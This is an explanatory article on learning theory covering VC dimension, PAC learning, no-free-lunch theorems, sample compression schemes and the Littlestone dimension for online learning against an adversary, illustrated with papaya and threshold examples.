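# VC dimension and Littlestone dimension: when learning is possible, and when the assumptions fail

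## Two ways of learning from data, and why some restriction is needed

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension and the Littlestone dimension measure how rich a set of prediction rules is. Both belong to learning theory, the part of computer science and statistics that studies when a program can learn to predict from examples and how many examples it needs. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the VC dimension around 1970 for data that arrive as independent random samples. Nick Littlestone introduced the Littlestone dimension in 1988 for data that arrive one item at a time, possibly from an opponent who wants the learner to fail. For yes-or-no predictions, each dimension is finite exactly when learning is possible in its setting.

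### Instances, labels and hypotheses

The task throughout is classification. The learner receives an item, the *instance*, and has to predict the correct answer for it, the *label*, which is either 0 or 1. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), uses the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to pick out the tasty ones at the market. Each papaya is an instance, described by its colour and softness, and its label is 1 if it tastes good and 0 if it does not.

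A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a label to every instance. A *hypothesis class*, written H, is a set of such rules, and someone must choose it before looking at any data. For the papayas, H might contain, for each rectangle, the rule "tasty if colour and softness fall inside this rectangle".

The running example is an even simpler class. Let each instance be a number between 0 and 1, say the softness of the fruit. Each cut point t in that interval gives one rule, which labels x as 1 if x is at least t and as 0 otherwise. These rules form the *threshold class* on [0,1], which is infinite even though each rule is simple.

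### A batch of independent examples

The first protocol separates training from testing. In training, the learner receives m instances drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which it does not know, along with their correct labels. It can study these labelled examples for as long as it likes before committing to a hypothesis h. In testing, h labels a new instance drawn from D, and the *error* of h is the probability that this label is wrong.

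The learner cannot compute this error because D is unknown. It can compute the training error, which is the fraction of the m examples that h gets wrong. The obvious strategy is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the examples. Suppose the threshold learner has seen 0.2 and 0.35 with label 0, and 0.6 and 0.9 with label 1. Every cut point above 0.35 and up to and including 0.6 fits these examples perfectly, and ERM may return any of them. If the true cut point is 0.5 and ERM returns 0.6, the hypothesis errs only on instances from 0.5 up to but not including 0.6. More examples will tend to narrow that gap.

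Without a restricted class, ERM can *overfit*, which means choosing a rule that fits the sample but predicts new examples poorly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises the label of every papaya in the sample and answers 0 (not tasty) for every other papaya. Its training error is zero, so ERM over the class of all rules may well choose it. But if colour and softness vary continuously, a new papaya almost never matches an old one exactly, so the rule answers 0 for almost every new papaya. If half of all papayas are tasty, its error is 1/2.

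In the *realizable* case, some hypothesis in H labels every example correctly. The learner can then aim for an error close to zero, but it cannot be certain of success, because a random sample may mislead. Even on an island where 70 per cent of the papayas are tasty, the newcomer might happen to taste only bad ones. The definition of success therefore has two tolerances, ε for the error and δ for the chance of an unlucky sample. Leslie Valiant introduced this notion of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. A class is *PAC learnable* if some learner has the following guarantee: for every ε and δ above zero there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, with at least that many examples, the learner's hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is strong because the same m(ε, δ) has to work for every distribution D and for every labelling that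 the class allows.

Realizability is often an unrealistic assumption. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule based only on colour and softness can be perfect. The *agnostic* version of the problem allows D to be any joint distribution over instances and labels, and requires only that the learner's error be at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in H. If the best rectangle misclassifies 10 per cent of papayas, the learner should misclassify little more than 10 per cent.

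### A game against an adversary

Independence is a convenient assumption, and frequently a false one. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, give the plain example of weather, where today's conditions affect tomorrow's. A spam filter has a harder time still, because the people who write spam change their messages in response to what the filter catches. The second protocol, *online learning*, makes no statistical assumption at all. It is a game in rounds, and round t goes like this:

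1. The adversary shows the learner an instance x_t.
2. The learner predicts its label.
3. The adversary reveals the true label y_t, and a wrong prediction counts as one mistake.

Then the next round begins. There is no training phase, so the learner is tested on each papaya and then learns from it. The adversary may know the learner's full algorithm and may choose each instance based on all the learner's predictions so far.

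An unrestricted adversary can force a mistake in every round by showing the same instance, waiting for the prediction, and announcing the opposite label. *Agnostic Online learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) states that "learning is hopeless if there is no correlation between past and present examples". The fixed distribution D supplies some of that correlation in the batch protocol, but in the online protocol the hypothesis class has to supply all of it.

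In the realizable case, at least one hypothesis in H must agree with every label in the game. A *mistake bound* is a number B such that the learner never makes more than B mistakes, however long the game lasts and whatever the adversary does within the rules. A class is *online learnable* if some learner has a finite mistake bound for it. This definition doesn't use ε or δ, and it considers only the worst case.

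In the agnostic case the adversary may announce any labels it likes. Even the best hypothesis in H may then go on making mistakes for ever, so a fixed limit on the learner's mistakes is out of reach. The measure of performance becomes the *regret*:

regret after T rounds = (mistakes of the learner) − (mistakes of the best single hypothesis in H on the same T rounds)

If the learner makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, makes 100, the regret is 30. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. The learner will have to make random predictions in this version of the game, so the definition uses its expected number of mistakes.

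### What happens if every labelling is allowed

The *no-free-lunch* theorem shows that we have to restrict H in the batch protocol, even though letting it contain every possible rule would guarantee that it contains the right one. The proof is short, and the version here is close to the one in Harvey (2018), *Machine Learning Theory*.

Suppose the domain has 2m points, D is uniform over them, and the learner sees m examples. Choose the true labelling f by flipping a fair coin for each point, then draw a fresh point x from D to test the learner's hypothesis h. The sample covers at most m of the 2m points, so x is outside the sample with probability at least 1/2. When it is, nothing the learner saw depends on the coin flip for f(x), so h(x) is wrong with probability exactly 1/2. Averaged over all labellings and samples, the error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling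 f must give an expected error no smaller than this average, so for that f the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David reach the same bound by pairing labellings instead of flipping coins, which perhaps shows the mechanism more clearly. Take two labellings that differ at one unseen point and agree everywhere else. Both produce the same training data, so the learner has to give the same answer at that point for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

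An expected error of 1/4 also means that the learner has an error of 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. Error never exceeds 1, so if this probability is p, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only when p is at least 1/7. On an infinite domain the argument works for every m, since there are always 2m points to choose. No sample size is enough, so the class of all labellings is not PAC learnable. With a domain of 10m points instead of 2m, the same reasoning gives an expected error of at least 0.45, which is hardly better than guessing. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the textbook's theorem for the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked mathematics.

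The theorem gives a bad labelling for each learner and sample size, but a different learner may do well on the same labelling. For example, a program that ignores the data and always outputs f has zero error when f is the true labelling. So the theorem rules out a single learner that succeeds on every task, but leaves open that each task has some learner that succeeds on it.

The online case is even simpler. Suppose the adversary shows a new instance in every round and chooses its label by a fair coin flip. Whatever method the learner uses, each prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, so the learner makes T/2 mistakes in expectation over T rounds. Because no instance appears twice, some labelling fits all the answers, and the game is realizable for the class of all labellings. If the domain is infinite, T can be arbitrarily large, so no finite mistake bound exists. Measuring regret instead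 does not help, because the best labelling in hindsight makes no mistakes and the expected regret is therefore also T/2. This adversary does not need to know how the learner works. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary that knows its method can contradict every prediction and force T mistakes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version of this that one can check by hand. Someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last one. So the method that expects tomorrow to resemble today has the same tally as the method that expects the opposite.

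This is close to an old problem in philosophy. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts his argument that every answer from experience already assumes the resemblance. The no-free-lunch bound quantifies the difficulty, because past labels favour neither label for a new instance unless we rule out some labellings.

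### Choosing a restriction

David Wolpert, whose results in the 1990s made the theorems famous, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion, and their objection seems right. The average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, and no algorithm can learn under that assumption. The proof above uses random labels only to show that a bad labelling exists, and does not imply that the world is random. The weaker conclusion that still holds is that no method using only data can do well wherever some other method does.

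ERM, by contrast, takes two inputs, the data and a class H. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it should be judged by how well it does relative to the class it is given. Learning theory as a whole adopts this standard. The choice of H makes the assumption about the world explicit, and the theorems show what follows from it.

The theory does not determine which H to choose. Sutherland (2023), in *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, points out that it has no objective notion of a simple hypothesis, only ways to express that the hypotheses in a set are similar enough to one another. For example, we could take the threshold class and reverse every rule's answer on one fixed, bizarre set of instances. The new rules look absurd, but they are exactly as easy to learn as the old ones, because a learner can reverse the labels on that set, proceed as before and reverse its answers there at the end. Choosing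 between the two classes therefore requires knowledge of papayas.

The error of the hypothesis that ERM returns is the sum of two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best hypothesis in H, which more data cannot reduce. The *estimation error* is the additional error that arises because ERM sees only a sample. A larger class can lower the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. At one extreme, the class of all labellings has the smallest possible approximation error, but the no-free-lunch argument shows that no sample size guarantees a small estimation error. At the other extreme, a class with a single hypothesis has no estimation error, but its approximation error may be very large.

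Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, sort the literature by whether it restricts the class, the process that generates the data, or both. The batch protocol restricts both, because it also requires independent draws from one distribution. The online game restricts only the class, so we would expect fewer classes to be learnable in it.

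Which classes are learnable depends on the protocol, and the number of hypotheses is a poor guide to which ones. Every finite class is learnable in both protocols. The threshold class is infinite, and Voitovych and colleagues cite it as easy to learn from independent data but impossible to learn against an unrestricted adversary. We therefore need a measure other than the number of hypotheses to tell whether a class is small enough to learn in each protocol.

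## VC dimension and learning from independent examples

Whether a class can be learned from independent examples depends on its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of instances that the class can label in every possible way. The idea came from a question about probability. By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of a single event in a long series of independent trials approaches the event's probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when one sample gives good estimates for a whole collection of events. They counted the different subsets that the events can pick out of a sample of r points. If, for some r, no sample yields all 2^r subsets, the count grows at most polynomially with the sample size, and the frequencies of all the events converge uniformly to their probabilities under every distribution.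 Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of these results in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, started from computation instead, looking for classes of concepts that a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. The paper shows that this is possible for whole classes of logical formulas if the learner is allowed a small probability of failure and a small error. Valiant uses an urn to show how such a guarantee can hold for every distribution. Suppose the urn contains marbles of ten types in unknown proportions, and we want to have seen types that make up at least 99 per cent of it. As long as the unseen types make up more than 1 per cent, each draw has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing a new type, and that can happen only ten times. By Valiant's bound, 2,921 draws are enough for 99 per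 cent confidence, whatever the proportions.

In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They kept Valiant's standard of success but at first ignored computing time. They proved that a class meets this standard exactly when Vapnik and Chervonenkis's count is less than 2^r for some r.

### Shattering

A class H *shatters* a set of k instances if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in H gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. H therefore has VC dimension d if it shatters at least one set of size d but no set of size d + 1.

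The threshold class shatters the single point 0.5, since a cut at 0.3 gives it label 1 and a cut at 0.7 gives it label 0. No threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. In the class of intervals, each rule gives label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside. This class shatters any two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2.

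Half-planes, which label everything on one side of a straight line 1, have VC dimension 3. Take three points that do not lie on one line. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, or leave all three on the same side. Either side can be labelled 1, so this gives all eight labellings. No set of four points can be labelled in all sixteen ways. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, any half-plane that contains the other three also contains it. Otherwise the points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No half-plane can contain two opposite corners and exclude the other two, because the crossing point would have to be both inside and outside it. In n dimensions, as Blumer and colleagues note, half-spaces have VC dimension n + 1.

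The papaya buyer's rectangles have VC dimension 4. The dimension is at least 4 because, when four points are arranged as a diamond, a rectangle can include or exclude each point independently. No set of five points allows this, because four of them are enough to fix the sides of the smallest rectangle around all five, and any rectangle that contains those four also contains the fifth.

The number of adjustable parameters is often a fair guide to the VC dimension, but a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. Thresholds, intervals and rectangles have one, two and four parameters, which match their VC dimensions, and the dimension of a neural network tends to grow with the number of weights. The exception is a class with a single parameter θ that labels x as follows: 1 if sin(2πθx) is negative, and 0 otherwise. If the instances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their labels are the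 successive binary digits of θ, because doubling x shifts the binary digits of θx one place to the left, and the sign of the sine depends on the first digit after the point. For example, θ = 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875, gives 1, 2 and 4 the labels 1, 0 and 1. (The extra 1 at the end keeps the sine away from zero.) Since a real number can have any string of digits, this class shatters arbitrarily large sets, so its VC dimension is infinite. A class can also have more parameters than its VC dimension. If we write the cut point of a threshold as the sum of ten adjustable numbers, there are ten parameters and the dimension is still 1.

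The dimension can also be much smaller than the number of hypotheses would suggest. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d hypotheses, so a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|. Blumer and colleagues consider the rules that a linear separator can define on strings of n bits. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) of them, so for n = 100, log₂|H| is at least 4,950, while the VC dimension is at most 101.

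### Why finite dimension is enough

Suppose H has VC dimension d, and look at the labellings it can produce on m instances. If m is larger than d, some labellings must be missing. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* shows that nearly all of them are missing once m is much larger than d:

number of labellings ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d

Here C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m, and e is about 2.718. For half-planes and 100 points, the sum is 166,751, while there are about 10^30 conceivable labellings. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the lemma in 1972. The 1971 paper contained a slightly weaker version, with d + 1 in place of d, and its proof adapts easily to give the stronger one.

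The proof removes one instance, x, and looks at the labellings that H produces on the other m − 1. Each of these extends to x either in one way or in both, with x labelled 0 or 1. The total for m instances is therefore the number of labellings on the m − 1, plus the number that extend both ways. The labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter d of the remaining instances, because adding x would then give a shattered set of size d + 1. They therefore form a class of dimension at most d − 1. If Φ(m,d) is the largest number of labellings that a class of dimension d can produce on m instances, then Φ(m,d) ≤ Φ(m−1,d) + Φ(m−1,d−1). The same rule generates Pascal's triangle, and the sum above follows by induction.

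The next step is *uniform convergence*. A class H has this property if, for a large enough sample, it is very likely that every hypothesis in H has a training error within ε of its true error, under any distribution. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, this is Bernoulli's theorem. For a finite class, we can add up each hypothesis's chance of failure. For an infinite class that sum would be infinite, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by using a second, imaginary sample.

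Suppose some hypothesis has a training error more than ε away from its true error. Draw m further examples. With probability at least 1/2 (once m is at least 2/ε²), the hypothesis will have an error on the new sample close to its true error, so its error rates on the two samples will differ by more than ε/2. It is therefore enough to show that such a difference is unlikely for every hypothesis. This removes the unknown true error from the problem, and only the 2m drawn examples matter. Two hypotheses that agree on all of them count as one, so the lemma leaves at most (2em/d)^d cases. In each case, we can imagine collecting all 2m examples first and then dividing them at random into two halves. A random division rarely puts many more of the errors in one half than in the other. The resulting bound is:

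probability that some hypothesis is off by more than ε ≤ 4 × (number of labellings of 2m points) × e^(−ε²m/8)

The number of labellings grows polynomially in m and the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product goes to zero. For the class of all labellings, this number would be 2^(2m) and the bound would be useless.

ERM then returns a hypothesis h whose true error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H, h*, by at most 2ε. The true error of h is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no larger than that of h*, because ERM minimizes training error. And the training error of h* is at most its true error plus ε. The argument doesn't require h* to have zero error, so it covers the agnostic case as well as the realizable one.

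### Why infinite dimension rules learning out

The converse follows from the no-free-lunch argument in the previous section, which, for a sample of size m, needs only a set of 2m instances on which every labelling is allowed. If H has infinite VC dimension, then for every m it shatters some set of 2m instances, meaning that every labelling of the set agrees with some hypothesis in H. The argument therefore applies even in the realizable case, and no sample size is enough.

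Together the two halves give the *fundamental theorem of PAC learning*. For labels 0 and 1, and apart from a mild technical condition on H that ensures the relevant probabilities exist, the following are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- ERM learns H, in the realizable and in the agnostic case.
- Some algorithm PAC learns H.

The last two lines are perhaps surprising. With two labels, ERM can learn every class that any algorithm can learn. Blumer and colleagues point out that if a class is learnable at all, a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε is enough, so no learnable class needs, say, exponentially many examples in 1/ε.

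Finite VC dimension is necessary only when one sample size must work for every distribution. If D puts all its weight on twenty papayas, a learner can memorise their labels, so even the class of all labellings is learnable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found the exact condition for uniform convergence under a particular distribution. Convergence holds if and only if the average logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on a random sample of size m, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. A class of infinite VC dimension may meet this condition for some distributions but not others.

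### How many examples it takes

For thresholds we can calculate the sample size directly. Suppose the learner cuts at the smallest example with label 1, or at the top of the range if it has seen none. If the true cut point is t, the learner's cut is never below t, and the learner errs only on instances between the two. Consider the strip that starts at t and extends upwards until it has probability 0.05. (If less than 0.05 lies above t, the error cannot exceed 0.05.) If at least one example falls in the strip, the error is at most 0.05. The chance that m independent examples all miss the strip is (1 − 0.05)^m, which is 0.051 for m = 58 and 0.048 for m = 59. So 59 examples give an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, for any continuous distribution on the instances.

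An ERM learner that may cut anywhere between the two groups of labels can err on either side of t, so it needs an example in each of two strips. The probability that it misses at least one strip is at most 2 × 0.95^m, which falls below 0.05 at m = 72. Blumer and colleagues use the same idea for rectangles, in the task of learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights. Their learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, so the argument uses four strips, each of probability ε/4. With the same tolerances, 351 examples are enough.

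The general theorems use only the VC dimension and not the strip argument, so they require considerably more examples. The table compares the sample sizes for thresholds with error 0.05 and confidence 95 per cent.

| Source of the figure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any learner whatever (Blumer and colleagues) | 57 |
| Learner that cuts at the smallest positive example | 59 |
| Any ERM learner for thresholds | 72 |
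| General bound for ERM in the realizable case, with d = 1 (Blumer and colleagues) | 1,284 |
| Uniform convergence bound above (Vapnik and Chervonenkis) | about 51,000 |

The last figure is also enough to make the training error of every threshold accurate to within 0.05, even when no threshold is perfect. But most of the difference comes from loose estimates in the proofs. The general bounds are more useful for showing how the sample size grows with d, ε and δ than for choosing a sample size.

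In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is of order d/ε. The lower bound comes from a shattered set of d instances in which one has probability 1 − 8ε and the others share the remaining 8ε equally. If the sample size m is (d − 1)/(32ε), the sample contains on average only (d − 1)/4 draws of these rare instances. On average, at least three quarters of them remain unseen and the learner mislabels half of those, so its expected error is at least 3ε. The confidence requirement adds a term of order log(1/δ)/ε.

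ERM comes close to this rate. Its classical upper bound is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and for decades nobody knew whether another learner could avoid the extra log(1/ε) factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gave a learner that does. It needs only order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

The learner takes a majority vote among many hypotheses, each of which fits a different part of the sample. The basic idea came from Hans Simon in 2015. Take two hypotheses, g and h, where g fits m examples that had no influence on h. If h has error p, about pm of those examples fall in the region where h is wrong. Because g fits these examples, its error in that region is roughly d/(pm) times a logarithm of pm/d. The probability that both are wrong is p times this, so p cancels except inside the logarithm. Since p is already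 small, the logarithm is much smaller than before. Simon repeated the step and reduced the extra factor to one that grows extremely slowly. Hanneke removed it by building the subsamples recursively, with large overlaps, so that each hypothesis is trained on more of the data.

Later work made the learner much simpler. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) showed that the same rate is achieved by *bagging*, a standard method in which each voter learns from a random resample of the data. In 2024 Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy asked whether three voters are enough. Their learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each, and takes the majority vote. They proved the optimal rate for the expected error and conjectured it for the full guarantee, which *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) now proves. The majority is wrong only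 where at least two of the three voters are wrong, so the proof has to bound the overlap of two independent error regions. The constant in the theorem is 10^7, which for the threshold task would mean about 800 million examples instead of 59. The theorem therefore settles the rate of growth but doesn't give a practical sample size.

In the agnostic case the sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of examples, whereas in the realizable case it doubles it. A single mistake is enough to discard a hypothesis when labels are perfect, but with noisy labels the learner has to compare frequencies. Suppose the label of some instance is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Determining which takes about 1/ε² observations of that instance, as does detecting a slightly biased coin. On a shattered set of d such instances, the learner has to do this for each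 one, which takes about d/ε² examples in total. ERM achieves this rate. The bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis has an additional logarithm, but Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, recalls a sharper version of their theorem without it.

### Compressing a sample

The threshold learner that cuts at the smallest positive example can discard all its other data. If the examples at 0.2 and 0.35 have label 0 and those at 0.6 and 0.9 have label 1, it needs to keep only the example at 0.6. Anyone who knows the method can use that example to rebuild the hypothesis and recover the other three labels. For rectangles, four examples are enough, one for each side. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth turned this observation into a definition. A *sample compression scheme* of size k consists of two procedures, a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor receives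 any sample that some hypothesis in H fits and keeps at most k of its examples, perhaps with a few extra bits. The reconstructor receives only what the compressor kept and must produce a rule that correctly labels every example in the original sample. The number k may not depend on the sample's size.

Littlestone and Warmuth proved that every class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. Once the k positions that the compressor keeps are fixed, the reconstructed rule depends only on the examples in those positions, so the other m − k examples can test it. A rule with error above ε labels all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). Multiplying this bound by the number of ways to choose the positions, at most about m^k, gives a bound that still approaches zero as m grows. For the threshold learner, this argument gives a sample size of 159 instead of 59, but it doesn't need shattering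 or a second sample.

They then asked whether the converse holds, meaning that every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a size proportional to d is always enough. *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs* (Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues, 2026) describes Floyd and Warmuth's counting argument, which shows that every class needs size at least d/5 and some classes need d. Early general schemes kept about d log m examples, a number that still grows with the sample size m.

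It took thirty years to find a bound that depends on d alone. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff (2016) obtained one by reconstructing the labels with a majority vote. A theorem from game theory guarantees that the hypotheses can be weighted so that, for every example in the sample, most of the weight is on hypotheses that label it correctly. They drew a short list of hypotheses at random from this weighting and stored the few examples needed to rebuild each one. The length of this list depends on the VC dimension of the *dual* class, in which instances and hypotheses exchange roles, and this can be exponential in d. The scheme therefore has size 2^O(d), far above the conjectured d.

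In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced the size to O(d² log² d) examples, plus O(d log² d) extra bits, in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. The proof was found by Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its instructions contained no hints about the method. It first reached a bound of about d^16, then improved it in steps through d^6 and d^3, at a total cost of about $344. The human co-authors, including Warmuth and Moran, simplified the argument and wrote it up. Five months earlier, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy had given the majority-of-three problem to public versions of two leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and neither produced a complete proof from the statement alone.

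The new proof also ends in a majority vote, but it identifies the voters without using the dual class. The compressor and the reconstructor share a fixed ordering of all the hypotheses in H. The compressor selects some instances from the sample, without their labels. These instances divide H into cells, where two hypotheses share a cell if they agree on all the selected instances, and the first hypothesis in each cell becomes a candidate voter. The reconstructor can compute the same candidates from the instances alone, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits their number. Another O(d log d) labeled examples are enough to determine the voters' weights.

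The hard part is choosing instances for which good weights exist. The compressor starts with all the weight on one hypothesis that fits the sample. In each round, it shifts weight towards hypotheses that come earlier in the ordering, while allowing only a little more error on each example. Either the candidates soon hold a quarter of the weight, which is enough to finish, or adding O(d log d) instances splits the cells and spreads the weight more widely among them. The proof measures this spread by its entropy, which rises by at least a fixed amount each time. The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, which the lemma keeps small, so the process stops after O(d log d) rounds. The total number of instances added is therefore O(d² log² d).

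The theorem bounds the size of the compressed sample but not the time needed to find it. The bound on the number of selected instances has a leading factor of more than 500 million. The theorem also does not improve the sample sizes above, because a scheme of size about d² gives a learning guarantee of order d²/ε up to logarithms, while d/ε was already known. It is interesting because it links learning to explaining, by showing that any sample from a learnable class, however large, has a summary whose size is polynomial in d. This link does not extend to tasks with infinitely many labels, where Cai and colleagues note that some learnable classes have no scheme of bounded size.

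The linear conjecture, that O(d) examples always suffice, remains open. The new scheme uses only O(d log d) labelled examples, and nearly all the excess over O(d) comes from the unlabelled instances that pick out the voters. A proof along the same lines would have to specify a good set of voters with far fewer instances. A refutation would need a family of classes whose smallest schemes grow faster than d, and nobody has found even one class that needs more than d labelled examples. The closest result to a counterexample is a class of dimension 2, found by Pálvölgyi and Tardos, that needs three examples when the scheme discards their labels. A stricter version of the problem requires the reconstructed rule to belong to H, which a majority vote usually does not. Chernikov showed, also in November 2026, that such schemes exist for every class of finite dimension, but with size 2^O(d), the same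 exponential bound that Moran and Yehudayoff had proved for ordinary schemes ten years earlier.

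## Littlestone dimension and learning from a sequence chosen by an adversary

Finite VC dimension guarantees learning when the examples are independent draws, but not when an adversary picks them. In that setting, whether a class can be learned depends on its Littlestone dimension. Littlestone (1988) introduced this quantity in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, while working on the practical problem of learning from many features without knowing which few matter. He asked how small a mistake bound can be for a given class in the realizable case.

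### Halving the set of candidates

Suppose first that H is finite. After each round, the learner can remove every hypothesis that disagrees with the announced label. ERM uses any remaining hypothesis to make the next prediction. Each mistake removes at least the hypothesis just used, so this learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes (Sutherland and Hu, 2025, *Online Learning*).

The learner can make that many mistakes. One example is the class of *point functions* on 1,000 instances, where each rule labels one instance 1 and all the others 0. The adversary shows the instance that the learner's current rule labels 1, and answers 0. The learner makes a mistake and eliminates only one rule, so the adversary can do this 999 times.

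The *halving algorithm* predicts the label that the majority of surviving hypotheses give. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the survivors. At least one hypothesis always remains, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂|H|. For the 1,000 point functions this bound is 9, but halving makes only one mistake. It predicts 0 until an instance turns out to have label 1, and then only the correct hypothesis remains. In the batch protocol, ERM learns every class that any algorithm can learn, but here the choice among the surviving hypotheses greatly affects the number of mistakes.

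Predicting with the majority of the surviving rules does not always minimize the worst-case number of mistakes. Littlestone gives an example with eight instances and nine rules. Five of the rules are point functions on the first five instances. The other four label those five instances 0 and the sixth 1, and they cover every combination of labels for the seventh and eighth. If the adversary presents the sixth instance first, halving predicts 0 by five votes to four. The adversary answers 1 and then forces two more mistakes on the last two instances, for a total of three. A learner that first predicts 1 makes at most two mistakes. If that prediction is wrong, only the five point functions remain, and they can cause only one more mistake. A good learner therefore has to estimate how many further mistakes each group of surviving rules could cause.

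### Mistake trees

The adversary wants to contradict the learner in each of the next d rounds. It can choose each instance based on the earlier labels, but whatever the learner predicts, some hypothesis in the class H must fit all the resulting labels. We can draw the adversary's plan as a *mistake tree*, a binary tree with an instance at every branching point and one branch for each label, 0 or 1. The tree is complete, with depth d, if every path from top to bottom passes through d instances. H shatters the tree if, for each of the 2^d paths, some hypothesis in H gives exactly the labels along that path.

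The *Littlestone dimension* of H is the depth of the deepest complete mistake tree that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters trees of every depth. A class with a single hypothesis has dimension 0. Littlestone used the term "optimal mistake bound" and considered only finite classes. In 2008, Shalev-Shwartz named the dimension after him and also applied it to infinite classes.

A class of eight thresholds is a small example. The instances are the whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the cut point t is a whole number from 1 to 8, where t = 8 labels everything 0. The top of the tree is the instance 4. If its label is 1, the cut point is at most 4 and the next instance is 2. If its label is 0, the cut point is at least 5 and the next instance is 6. The table shows the tree down to the third level.

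| Label of 4 | Second instance | Its label | Third instance | Cut points still possible before the third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 and 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 and 8 |

The third label rules out one of the last two cut points, so each of the eight paths fits exactly one threshold. This tree has depth 3. A deeper complete tree would need at least sixteen hypotheses, and the class has only eight, so its Littlestone dimension is 3.

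### Why the dimension equals the number of mistakes

If H shatters a complete tree of depth d, the adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes. It shows the instance at the root, waits for the prediction, announces the opposite label and follows the branch with that label to the next instance, repeating this for d rounds. Because H shatters the tree, some hypothesis in H fits all the announced labels. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the adversary can do this for any d, so no finite mistake bound exists.

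Randomising its predictions lets the learner avoid at most half of the mistakes. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz pointed out in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009) that the adversary can walk down the tree by flipping a fair coin at each branching point. Every prediction is then wrong with probability 1/2, so the learner makes d/2 mistakes in expectation.

For the other direction we need a learner that never makes more than d mistakes. Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* keeps a list of surviving hypotheses, as halving does. A new instance x divides them into those that label it 0 and those that label it 1. The algorithm predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, rather than the larger number of hypotheses, and may predict either label if the dimensions are equal.

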